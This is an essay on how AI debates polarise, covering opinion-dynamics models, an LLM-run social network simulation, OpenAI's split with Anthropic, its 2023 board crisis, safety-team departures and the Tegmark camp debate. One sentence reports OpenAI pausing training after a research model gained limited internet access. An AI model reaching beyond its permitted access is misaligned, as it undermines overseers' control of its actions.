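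In these models, a process is "scale-independent" if it meets two conditions. Its rule must refer only to things like who is friendly with whom, how far apart two opinions are or which side is ahead, never to the number of people, and that number must make little difference to the result. The same process can then divide ten colleagues or a nation. A model can show this only for its simulated people, because real people might follow the rule in an office but not in an election.

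### Friends, enemies and three camps

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that likes and dislikes have to fit together, so that it is awkward, for example, when two of a person's friends are enemies. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary turned the idea into mathematics in 1956. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research on it. A signed network is a set of points, which can stand for people, companies or countries, joined by lines that are each marked plus for a friendly relation or minus for a hostile one. A triangle in the network is balanced if the signs of its three lines multiply to +1, counting each plus as +1 and each minus as −1.

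| Relations in the triangle | Product | Balanced? | Familiar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three friendly | +1 | Yes | The friend of my friend is my friend |
| One friendly, two hostile | +1 | Yes | The enemy of my enemy is my friend |
| Two friendly, one hostile | −1 | No | The friend of my friend is my enemy |
| Three hostile | −1 | No | The enemy of my enemy is my enemy |

If everyone has a relation with everyone else and every triangle is balanced, the network contains at most two blocs, with only friendship inside each and only hostility between them. *Partitioning signed networks* (2018) sets out the proof formally. It starts with any person, say Ann, and puts her and her friends in one bloc and her enemies in the other. Two of Ann's friends must be friends with each other, or their triangle with her would have exactly one hostile relation and be unbalanced. Two of her enemies must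 also be friends with each other, or their triangle with her would have three hostile relations, which is also unbalanced. A friend and an enemy of Ann's must be enemies of each other, or their triangle with her would have only one hostile relation. If Ann has no enemies, everyone is in one friendly bloc.

Suppose that AI safety, AI ethics and the accelerationists are all hostile to one another. The product is −1. Making any one relation friendly changes it to +1, so the rule predicts that two camps will ally against the third. It doesn't predict which two, and the camps' opinions don't determine this either, since any two camps share some views that the third opposes. A common opponent can even unite people who disagree about most of politics, as when left and right both opposed a moratorium on state AI laws.

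The prediction gets vaguer as the number of camps grows. Gage's six political factions have 15 relations between them, which allows 32,768 patterns of friendship and hostility. Only 32 of these are balanced, but 31 of those split the factions into two blocs, each in a different way. A balanced pattern may also be hard to reach, because each relation belongs to four triangles and a reconciliation that balances one triangle can unbalance another.

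James Davis later relaxed the rule by ruling out only triangles with exactly one hostile relation. The enemy of an enemy may then be a friend or an enemy, so any number of mutually hostile blocs can persist. A funder with friends in two hostile camps is in an awkward position under either rule.

The two rules therefore disagree about the three camps, and evidence from other networks doesn't settle which is right. *Balance in signed networks* (2018) found that real networks are more balanced than expected by chance, at least on some measures. *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* (2023) found that real networks tend to divide into several groups, which favours Davis's rule. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the evidence is strongest for single triangles and weakest for whole networks, and that the result for any one network depends on how researchers measure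 balance and what they compare it with.

The theory also treats each camp as a single actor with one attitude to each of the others, and it assumes the original hostility rather than explaining it. If two camps mostly ignore each other, there is no line between them, so they can't form a triangle with a third camp.

### Listening only to people nearby

Signed networks leave out people's opinions. Two groups, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, and Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, developed models based on them. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) dates these models to 2000. Each person's opinion is a number, and people listen only to those whose number is within a certain distance of their own, called their tolerance. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone moves in each round to the average of all the opinions within their tolerance, including their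 own.

Suppose six people rate how strictly the state should regulate AI, from 0 to 10. They start at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each has a tolerance of 2. The person at 0 listens only to the person at 2 and moves to 1, the average of their ratings. The person at 2 listens to both neighbours and doesn't move, because the average of 0, 2 and 4 is 2.

| Round | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
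| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2.3, 4, 6, 7.7, 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.9, 2.6, 4.1, 5.9, 7.4, 8.1 |
| 4 | 2.3, 2.9, 4.2, 5.8, 7.1, 7.7 |
| 5 | 3.1, 3.1, 3.8, 6.2, 6.9, 6.9 |
| 6 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 |

For a while the two moderates draw closer together. The people at the ends are also moving inwards, and after round 4 each is close enough to influence the nearer moderate. This pulls the moderates apart, to a distance of 2.4, and they stop listening to each other. The group is then split into two camps that cannot influence each other.

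With a tolerance of 1, nobody in this group would listen to anyone else, and all six opinions would stay the same. With a tolerance of 4, all six people would agree on 5 after three rounds. Adding people has much less effect than changing the tolerance. If a hundred people held each of the six starting opinions, every average would be the same, and the 600 people would split into two camps of 300 in the same six rounds.

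Models can also leave out the number of people and track only the share who hold each opinion. Using a model of this kind, *Analysis of mean-field approximation for Deffuant opinion dynamics on networks* (2022) finds that tolerance determines the number of final clusters. In Deffuant's model, people meet in pairs and move towards each other if their opinions are close enough. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for this model: on a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of *r* leaves about 1/(2*r*) clusters. A tolerance of 1 on the ten-point scale corresponds to 0.1, so a large crowd would end up in about five clusters. Six people spaced two points apart would never change their opinions, because nobody's opinion is close enough to anyone else's. Group size can therefore matter when it leaves gaps between opinions, but tolerance matters far more.

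This simple version assumes that everyone has the same tolerance, that it never changes and that there is only one question to disagree about. It also includes no facts that could prove anyone wrong. Averaging can only draw opinions inwards, and the six people, who started up to ten points apart, finished 3.3 apart. The model can explain how the middle empties, but not how the discussion groups in Colorado ended up with more extreme views than they started with.

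Opinions can become more extreme if people also react against their opponents. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* presents a model in which people are drawn towards their own party and repelled by the other. If the repulsion is stronger, that alone is enough to polarise the population. More contact between the parties then makes polarisation easier, presumably because it gives people more opponents to react against. This complicates the idea that ties between groups reduce hostility, since the effect depends largely on how people feel about each other when they meet.

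### Researchers who distrust each other's results

People who argue about AI usually want to be right and can look at evidence. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) asked whether a group of honest researchers could still divide permanently. They had in mind the dispute over Lyme disease. Some doctors believe that the infection can persist for years and prescribe long courses of antibiotics, but most disagree and point to trials in which long treatment did no good. Allen Steere, who identified the disease in the 1970s, was receiving death threats from patients by the 1990s after warning that doctors were diagnosing it too readily. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regards the other doctors as quacks and is suspected in turn of serving industry.

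In the model, each researcher chooses between treatment A, which everyone knows works half the time, and treatment B, which is slightly better. The researchers know only that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and report the results to everyone. The rest use A, which produces no new evidence. When all the researchers fully trust each other's reports, they always end up agreeing, usually on the right answer.

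O'Connor and Weatherall then made trust depend on agreement. When Jill hears a result from Ian, she doesn't take it as certain. Her new credence is a weighted average of what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it were not:

new credence = *t* × (credence if real) + (1 − *t*) × (credence if not real)

The weight *t* is how sure she is that the result is real, and it falls as the distance *d* between her credence and Ian's grows:

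*t* = 1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability she gave to such a result before hearing of it, and *m* sets how fast distrust grows. If she agrees with him exactly, *d* is 0 and she is certain of the result. Once *d* × *m* reaches 1, *t* equals *p*, and his report does not change her beliefs.

Suppose *m* is 2, so that influence ends when two people's credences are 0.5 apart, and B's true success rate is 0.6. Ian starts with a credence of 0.6 and Jill with 0.3. Ian tries B ten times and it works seven times, which raises his credence to 0.88. Jill would have reached 0.68 if she had trusted him fully, but she discounts his report and reaches only 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so she will trust his next report less. If she had started at 0.2, she would have reached only 0.27, leaving a gap of 0.61, and she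 would ignore whatever he published for as long as he remained that confident.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulated groups ended up divided, 40 per cent agreed on the truth and 10 per cent agreed on the wrong answer. They warn against reading much into these percentages, which depend on the settings. The effect of distrust is more informative. When *m* was 1 or less, so that people never quite stopped listening, every group eventually agreed, though at exactly 1 this typically took two or three times as long as with full trust. Groups stayed divided only when people completely ignored colleagues whose beliefs were far from their own. In another version, where people treated an opponent's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite, division was slightly more common and the side that was wrong became ever more certain.

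O'Connor and Weatherall tested groups of 2 to 20 researchers and found that larger groups divided only slightly more often. Part of that difference comes from their definition, since they counted a group as divided if even one researcher kept dissenting.

Nobody in the model had status or loyalty to protect, and everyone received every report, so echo chambers can't explain the result. Two AI camps that dismiss each other's studies may each be making a defensible judgement about whom to trust, even if they look tribal. A follow-up, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), lets people hold several beliefs and base their trust on all of them. A dispute over when AI will surpass humans could then reduce each side's trust in the other's research on bias.

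No one in the model lies, though, and in practice distrust is sometimes wise. American tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 that spread misleading results, and scientists who discounted its work were right. An outsider can't use the model to judge whether a particular camp deserves distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since entrenched researchers may listen to someone whose views are closer to their own.

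### Which party takes which side

Once two groups exist, they may still have no settled position on a new question. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) investigated how American parties might acquire one. In the first experiment, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers randomly assigned them to ten separate "worlds". In two, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw which party had been more likely to agree so far in their own world, and each answer updated this information for the next person.

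This information made the parties disagree much more. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans rose from 10 percentage points to 29. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree with a statement in one world was more likely to disagree with it in another. In one world, for example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, and in four others it was the reverse.

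The first ten people to answer strongly influenced how the parties divided. Their party gap on an issue predicted the gap among everyone who came later, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match). Opinions in the two worlds without influence predicted it less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. A person inside one of these worlds could easily have believed that the party lines followed from deep principles. Macy and colleagues also mention a real-world reversal in 1971, when Richard Nixon imposed wage and price controls and ordinary Republicans came to support them.

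The second experiment limits the claim. Its 2,310 participants could win $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement, and they had to choose an explanation for their party's position before answering. This seems to have made them think more about the issue, and 38 per cent of predictions went against the trend shown on screen. Opinions in the worlds without influence now predicted the outcome better than the first ten people's answers did (0.69 against 0.42).

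Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, worked out when an accidental lead should last. Suppose 45 per cent of people choose the less appealing of two options when both are equally popular. If taking a narrow lead adds ten percentage points, 55 per cent will choose it and the lead can last. If only 35 per cent choose it at equal popularity, the same boost brings it to 45 per cent and the lead disappears. On 19 of the 20 issues in Macy's data, the party less inclined to support a statement became its main supporter in at least one world. In another experiment, mostly on matters of taste, the less appealing option never won on any of seven questions, even after the experimenters gave it a false head start of about 110 votes to 10.

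The design explains part of the difference. Macy's participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead had as much influence as a huge one. They also answered alone, about issues chosen because few people had firm views on them. The experiment is therefore most informative about AI questions that are new to the public, and much less so about those on which people already have strong opinions or money at stake. Because the rule depends on which side leads, a few people who speak early could in principle sway a small office or a large party.

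### A simulated social network

In the models so far, simulated people follow a line or two of arithmetic. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) instead used a language model, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to run the 500 users of a small social network. Each user had a biography based on an American election survey, including age, income, religion, interests and party. Over 10,000 steps, users could post about the news, repost other users and follow them.

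The users soon divided by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this by subtracting the share of links inside groups from the share between them, so a score of −1 means that nobody follows anyone on the other side. The average score was −0.84, so about 92 per cent of links were inside a group. Attention also became very unequal, with the top tenth of users having 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. Strongly partisan users had slightly more followers than others.

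Larooij and Törnberg describe this as happening without a recommendation algorithm, but in the basic version half of each user's feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen because other users had reposted them often. Better evidence comes from a version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order. Attention became much more equal, but the party divide did not shrink, and the link between extreme views and popularity grew stronger. Showing users more posts from the other party changed little. The most effective of the six remedies promoted posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, but it moved the index only to −0.74, which means 87 per cent of links were inside groups.

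Larooij and Törnberg blame a feedback loop. People repost what provokes them, reposts introduce users to new accounts, and the accounts they then follow determine what they see next. If they are right, there is reason to doubt that changing the feed alone can bring the AI camps together online. Their simulation measured whom users followed, not how they felt, so it doesn't contradict the experiment on X, in which hiding hostile posts made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

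The simulation can't show where the division came from, because its users had party identities from the start and the language model had learned from text in which Democrats and Republicans already behave like opponents. The results may reflect imitation of real partisans more than how networks work. Two other language models gave similar results, but they had presumably learned from similar text. The simulation was also tested at only one size, so it doesn't show what would happen with fifty users or fifty million.

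### Divisions inside divisions

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues in *Methods of Discovery* (2004) that the issues that separate one research method from another also separate strands within each method, and strands within those strands. This is a stronger claim than that one mechanism works at every size, because the issues themselves recur. Suppose a department divides into people who count things and people who interpret them. Some interpreters will want to sort their interviews into categories and count how many fall into each, and others will object for the same reasons they became interpreters. In *Chaos of Disciplines*, Abbott compares opposing schools of thought to fractals, shapes whose parts resemble the whole.

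The AI safety camp has a division of this sort. Its members disagree with accelerationists about how much caution is needed, and its stricter and more moderate wings disagree about the same question. The label a person receives therefore depends on who is applying it. An accelerationist may call a researcher at Anthropic a doomer, while someone who wants to shut down all AI development may call the same researcher reckless.

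The same mechanism can split groups of any size without the same issue recurring in each. Distrust, for example, could split a company over its chief executive and a country over data centres. Abbott's pattern does require the same issue to recur inside each half. That pattern is easy to find if you look for it, because almost any two people differ in how cautious they are. A fair test would name the issue in advance and check whether it divides the smaller group more than other issues do. A repeated division also doesn't have to be bitter. Abbott remarks that social scientists often use methods that imply other people's methods are useless, but that most of the time they happily ignore each other.

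Anthropologists use a related idea, segmentary opposition, to explain both why groups split and when they unite. E. E. Evans-Pritchard described it in the 1930s and 1940s among the Nuer, a people of what is now South Sudan. Two branches of a family might feud with each other but stand together against a more distant branch, and all of them might unite against another tribe. Once the threat passed, the old quarrels could resume. Applied to AI, the idea predicts that the two wings of the safety camp will argue less while accelerationists are winning and more when that pressure eases.

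Later anthropologists found that real feuds often departed from this scheme. It is based on groups that sit inside larger groups, so that each person belongs to one group at every level and knows which opponent is more distant. Family trees come close to that structure, but the AI camps don't. Under the scheme, someone like Musk, who has backed both the safety camp and the tech right, has no obvious side to take.

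## A split inside one company: OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

In 2017 OpenAI had about 60 employees. Its leaders wanted to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental work, and they agreed that no single person should control it. Within ten years, some of those leaders were running a hostile rival, the board had dismissed and reinstated the chief executive, and several safety leaders had left.

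### The founders of Anthropic leave

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a warm announcement, OpenAI (2020) said it expected the new project to "focus less on product development and more on research", and Sam Altman, the chief executive, looked forward to years of collaboration. Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

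Amodei's later explanations for leaving were harsher. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said OpenAI's leaders had accepted that more computing power and data would make AI far more capable, but had not taken the consequences seriously. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he called the disagreements about safety real but "not sufficient to leave". He said he left because he could not trust the people in charge.

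Hagey and Jin of the *Wall Street Journal*, in an account that To Vima republished, interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found that the leaders had been fighting for years before the split. The friendly announcement was therefore probably the least frank version of the story, and competition between the companies probably doesn't fully explain why later versions were worse.

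Some of the fights were about what to do with the technology. In 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder, suggested raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason. He considered quitting but stayed.

Other fights were about rank and credit. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project. He felt that Altman played down Amodei's part in the company's work, and he got angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted him in 2019, the email to the board included a promise that he would get as much publicity as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Amodei's allies in the office became known as "the pandas" after he wore a panda outfit to his sister's wedding.

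In 2018 Altman assured Dario Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman had also told those two that they could fire him if he did a bad job, as Amodei later learned. In 2020 Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of plotting against him and said that another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about.

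It is hard to say how much belief, status and distrust each contributed to the split, because they were so intertwined. The order of events supports Dario Amodei's own account, since a serious disagreement in 2017 did not make him leave but a collapse of trust three years later did. At Sherif's Middle Grove camp, boys who were already friends would not turn on each other, but friendship did not prevent conflict at OpenAI. Brockman and Daniela Amodei had been friends before he recruited her, and by March 2020 he was accusing her in a written review of abusing her power.

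### From colleagues to competitors

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. By that measure, OpenAI and Anthropic now look more alike than his memo would suggest. Both sell chatbots, are worth more than $300 billion and are moving towards a stock market listing. Part of the reason is their shared belief that better AI needs much more computing power, which someone has to pay for. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

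The dislike between OpenAI and Anthropic has grown. In February 2026, just after OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in chatbots, Anthropic made television commercials mocking the idea. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and Anthropic "authoritarian". Amodei had told colleagues that the legal battle between Altman and Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

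This is close to affective polarisation, but not a pure case, because the companies still disagree about some important things, such as military work. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use AI. Hostility can also be good for business. Anthropic's internal strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which works better if customers think the rivals are unhealthy.

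### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. In a statement on OpenAI's website, it said it did so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

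Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tried to hire both men. The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that, as Drew reported for *The Information*, could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. On Monday 20 November staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever. On the 21st the board agreed to take Altman back, and by the 22nd the news was public. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

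Many outsiders thought this was a battle between camps, and that directors close to effective altruism had seen something frightening in the laboratory and tried to stop an accelerationist. "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain, and Fortune (2024) reproduces a post in which the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen asked it.

The story had some basis. Toner had links to Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. A month before the dismissal, she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever also recalled that Toner was the director most in favour of the merger. He said that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, she answered that this would be consistent with the company's mission.

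Sutskever did more than anyone to start the crisis, but he doesn't fit the story well. He had written the directors a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Yet he was very unhappy about the idea of merging with Anthropic, thought Toner's article was close to inappropriate, and had at one point supported removing her from the board.

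Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who was not known to belong to either camp. She complained that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, also blamed a breakdown of trust. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the decision to fire Altman did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". A committee of the new board had hired the firm, and the full report is still secret, so the summary alone is weak evidence. But Toner, who had lost her board seat and had no reason to help OpenAI, gave a similar explanation under oath. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman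 defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, quote her as saying that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour related to honesty and resistance to oversight. Altman denied being dishonest.

Still, trust and safety are hard to separate when a board's job is to make sure that a company is careful. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If true, this was a matter of both honesty and safety. The evidence is thin, however. Sutskever included a version of the story in his memo, but admitted in the deposition that he had got it from Murati and did not know whether the review had happened. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI in a dispute over the company's nonprofit mission. It did not decide why the board had fired Altman.

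Over 90 per cent of employees signed the staff letter, but for different reasons, which makes it just as easy to misread. The signatories were an alliance, and outsiders who counted them as a single camp, for Altman and against caution, were guessing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said at the trial that she signed because she expected everyone to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety, according to a report carried by Sarkari Forms. Sutskever signed to save the company from destruction.

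### The safety departures

Some of the best-known people who worked on safety left in the following year.

| | Role at OpenAI | Left | Went on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Found Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, led alignment work | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
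| Miles Brundage | Led the AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | AI policy work |
| Lilian Weng | Led safety work | November 2024 | Thinking Machines |

Leike protested openly, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others are harder to assign to a camp. Sutskever, whom outsiders had portrayed as frightened of AI, said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and later testified that he had a new research idea that suited a new company. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists both Weng and Schulman as having gone to Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, which is not especially a safety-camp company.

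OpenAI also disbanded its safety teams. In 2023 it had promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. It dissolved that team in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October and a successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, The Next Web recounts. *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, from The Decoder, reports that Altman explained himself to the *New Yorker* by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. That sounds like a statement of identity, but he made it years after the board crisis, and in 2019 he had publicly warned that releasing the full version of GPT-2 was too dangerous.

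David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, had resigned by October 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic* he called OpenAI's culture "broken". His main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants the rigour of a nuclear power plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. They disagree about how to manage risk, and a reader can follow the dispute without knowing which camp anyone belongs to.

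### What leaving does to those who stay

When people leave a company, the divide between camps can sharpen even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten colleagues rate how cautious their company should be, from 0 to 10. The two most cautious leave to start a rival, and two more follow later.

| | Old company | Average | New company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 | 5.5 | | |
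| Two leave | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4.8 | 8, 9 | 8.5 |
| Two more leave | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.3 | 6, 6, 8, 9 | 7.3 |

The people at 6 start out close to the average. After the first departures they are the most cautious people left, which gives them a reason to go next. Each round of departures makes the old company more uniform. The new company starts out very uniform and becomes less so as milder people join. If the discussion groups in Colorado are a guide, those who stay at the old company may also drift further from caution once they mostly talk to one another.

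Something like the first half of this seems to have happened at OpenAI, though without staff surveys the evidence is indirect. Fortune (2024) notes that directors with business and technology backgrounds replaced a mostly technical and academic group. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell told the court the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". She also showed how one exit leads to another. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it offered the members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left, as did about half the team.

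Hiring may have changed OpenAI more than departures did. Robinson had been there for only three and a half years and was already "among the longest-tenured employees". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, which suggests that some cautious people remain. Those who left have not all settled at Anthropic. Schulman stayed there for about six months, and 10News describes researchers quitting both companies.

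Money explains less of this than one might expect. It probably led more employees to sign the staff letter, since those with shares in OpenAI stood to lose them if the company collapsed. But Sutskever, whose stake is now worth about $7 billion, testified that he was not worried about his shares that weekend. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. The salary he gave up is stronger evidence than his own account of his motives.

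People who left OpenAI often had both principled and self-interested reasons to go. When a safety team was disbanded, its researchers lost both a cause and a career path, and rivals paid well for their experience. Leaving in 2024 was therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it looked. The Amodeis took a bigger risk in 2020, when Anthropic did not yet exist and ChatGPT was still two years away.

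## A split inside one movement: AI safety advocates on building or stopping

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Justen, its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Because the statement did not specify what anyone should do, people who wanted to stop AI development and people who were leading it could both sign.

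The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was more specific. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 800 people had signed by the launch on 22 October, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, that he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign and that none did.

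People can refuse to sign without wanting a race. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the post that nobody agrees on what "superintelligence" means or how working towards it differs from ordinary AI development. He added that a ban would probably drive the work into secrecy. Another commenter, who had signed the 2023 statement, objected to making public approval a condition, pointing out that the public once opposed good things such as seat-belt laws and the smallpox vaccine. Tegmark thinks lawmakers can settle the definitions later, once there is political will for a ban.

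Career concerns also affected the number of signatures. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared the professional consequences. Barak assured colleagues at OpenAI that they had nothing to fear, but others pointed out that nobody could promise this would remain true.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark's post sorts people who consider themselves part of the AI safety community into two groups. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because racing might lead to loss of control, tyranny or extinction. Tegmark adds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines,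 which companies can't sell until independent experts approve them.

Raemon, a LessWrong regular, accepted that the disagreement was real but objected to the title. Raemon argued that asking people which side they are on encourages them to think about sides instead of weighing one specific belief. Others feared that people who might have changed their minds quietly would hold their views more firmly if they felt insulted. One pointed to climate change in the United States, where doubt grew despite mounting evidence because the question had become partisan. Another replied that most countries had avoided this, and that it was far from clear that polarisation was what held climate policy back.

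Tegmark's defenders replied that the conflict exists whether or not anyone names it. They argued that the safety movement had been lumping together people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it. The commenter TsviBT went further and wrote that calling support for racing a nuanced view was like calling it nuanced to dispute that smoking causes cancer, as some statisticians did.

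Several people did not fit neatly into either camp. One wanted a global deal and more safety work in case the deal never comes, but did not want a relatively responsible company to halt unilaterally. A PauseAI member who sided with Camp B could imagine weighing the same considerations differently and ending up at Anthropic, and wanted to cooperate with people who had. Someone else proposed a Camp C for people who work both to stop the race and to make AI safe if it continues. In a LessWrong poll with only about 30 voters, the most popular option was a global pause now. Hardly anyone wanted a unilateral pause, and there was strong opposition to never building human-level AI.

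TsviBT called Camp C fake, arguing that most people who claim to be in it support racing in practice. An opponent offered staff at Open Philanthropy as counterexamples because they fund both kinds of work, but the two could not agree on what would count as evidence. The opponent complained that, by TsviBT's standard, anyone named as a member of Camp C was being dishonest.

Raemon's objection to the title is sound. Tajfel and Wilkes found that labels alone made people exaggerate the gap between similar lines, and Tegmark's labels could easily put Barak, who objected to the wording of a ban, on the same side as an executive who wants to win a race. The broader worry, that naming the sides creates them, is weaker. The two wings already had different employers, funders and plans, and Justen describes "open wounds" and persistent online attacks between them. The defenders are also right that a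 company must either train its next model or not, and that goodwill doesn't remove this conflict. But the conflict isn't evidence of anyone's motives. If every apparent member of Camp C counts as insincere, no evidence could show that the camp exists.

Some people also changed camps. One commenter used to think it best to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave up this view after realising how hard it would be to make such a system safe. The commenter thought that vague warnings had not sped up the change, but that technical questions about exactly how the plan would work might have. This looks more like a change of belief than of loyalty.

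### The case for working at a frontier lab

Much of the dispute concerns Anthropic. Justen reports that people close to Yudkowsky tend to see the company as a hypocrite that speeds up a technology it calls dangerous, while people close to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, tend to see it as a cautious company that may prevent a disaster. The second group argues that only a company with the most advanced models can do some kinds of safety research, press its rivals to match its commitments and credibly warn governments when something goes wrong.

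Amodei calls the pressure on rivals a "race to the top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he explains how it works in hiring. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. There is little evidence for the method beyond his own account, and it would also reward practices that impress recruits without making AI safer.

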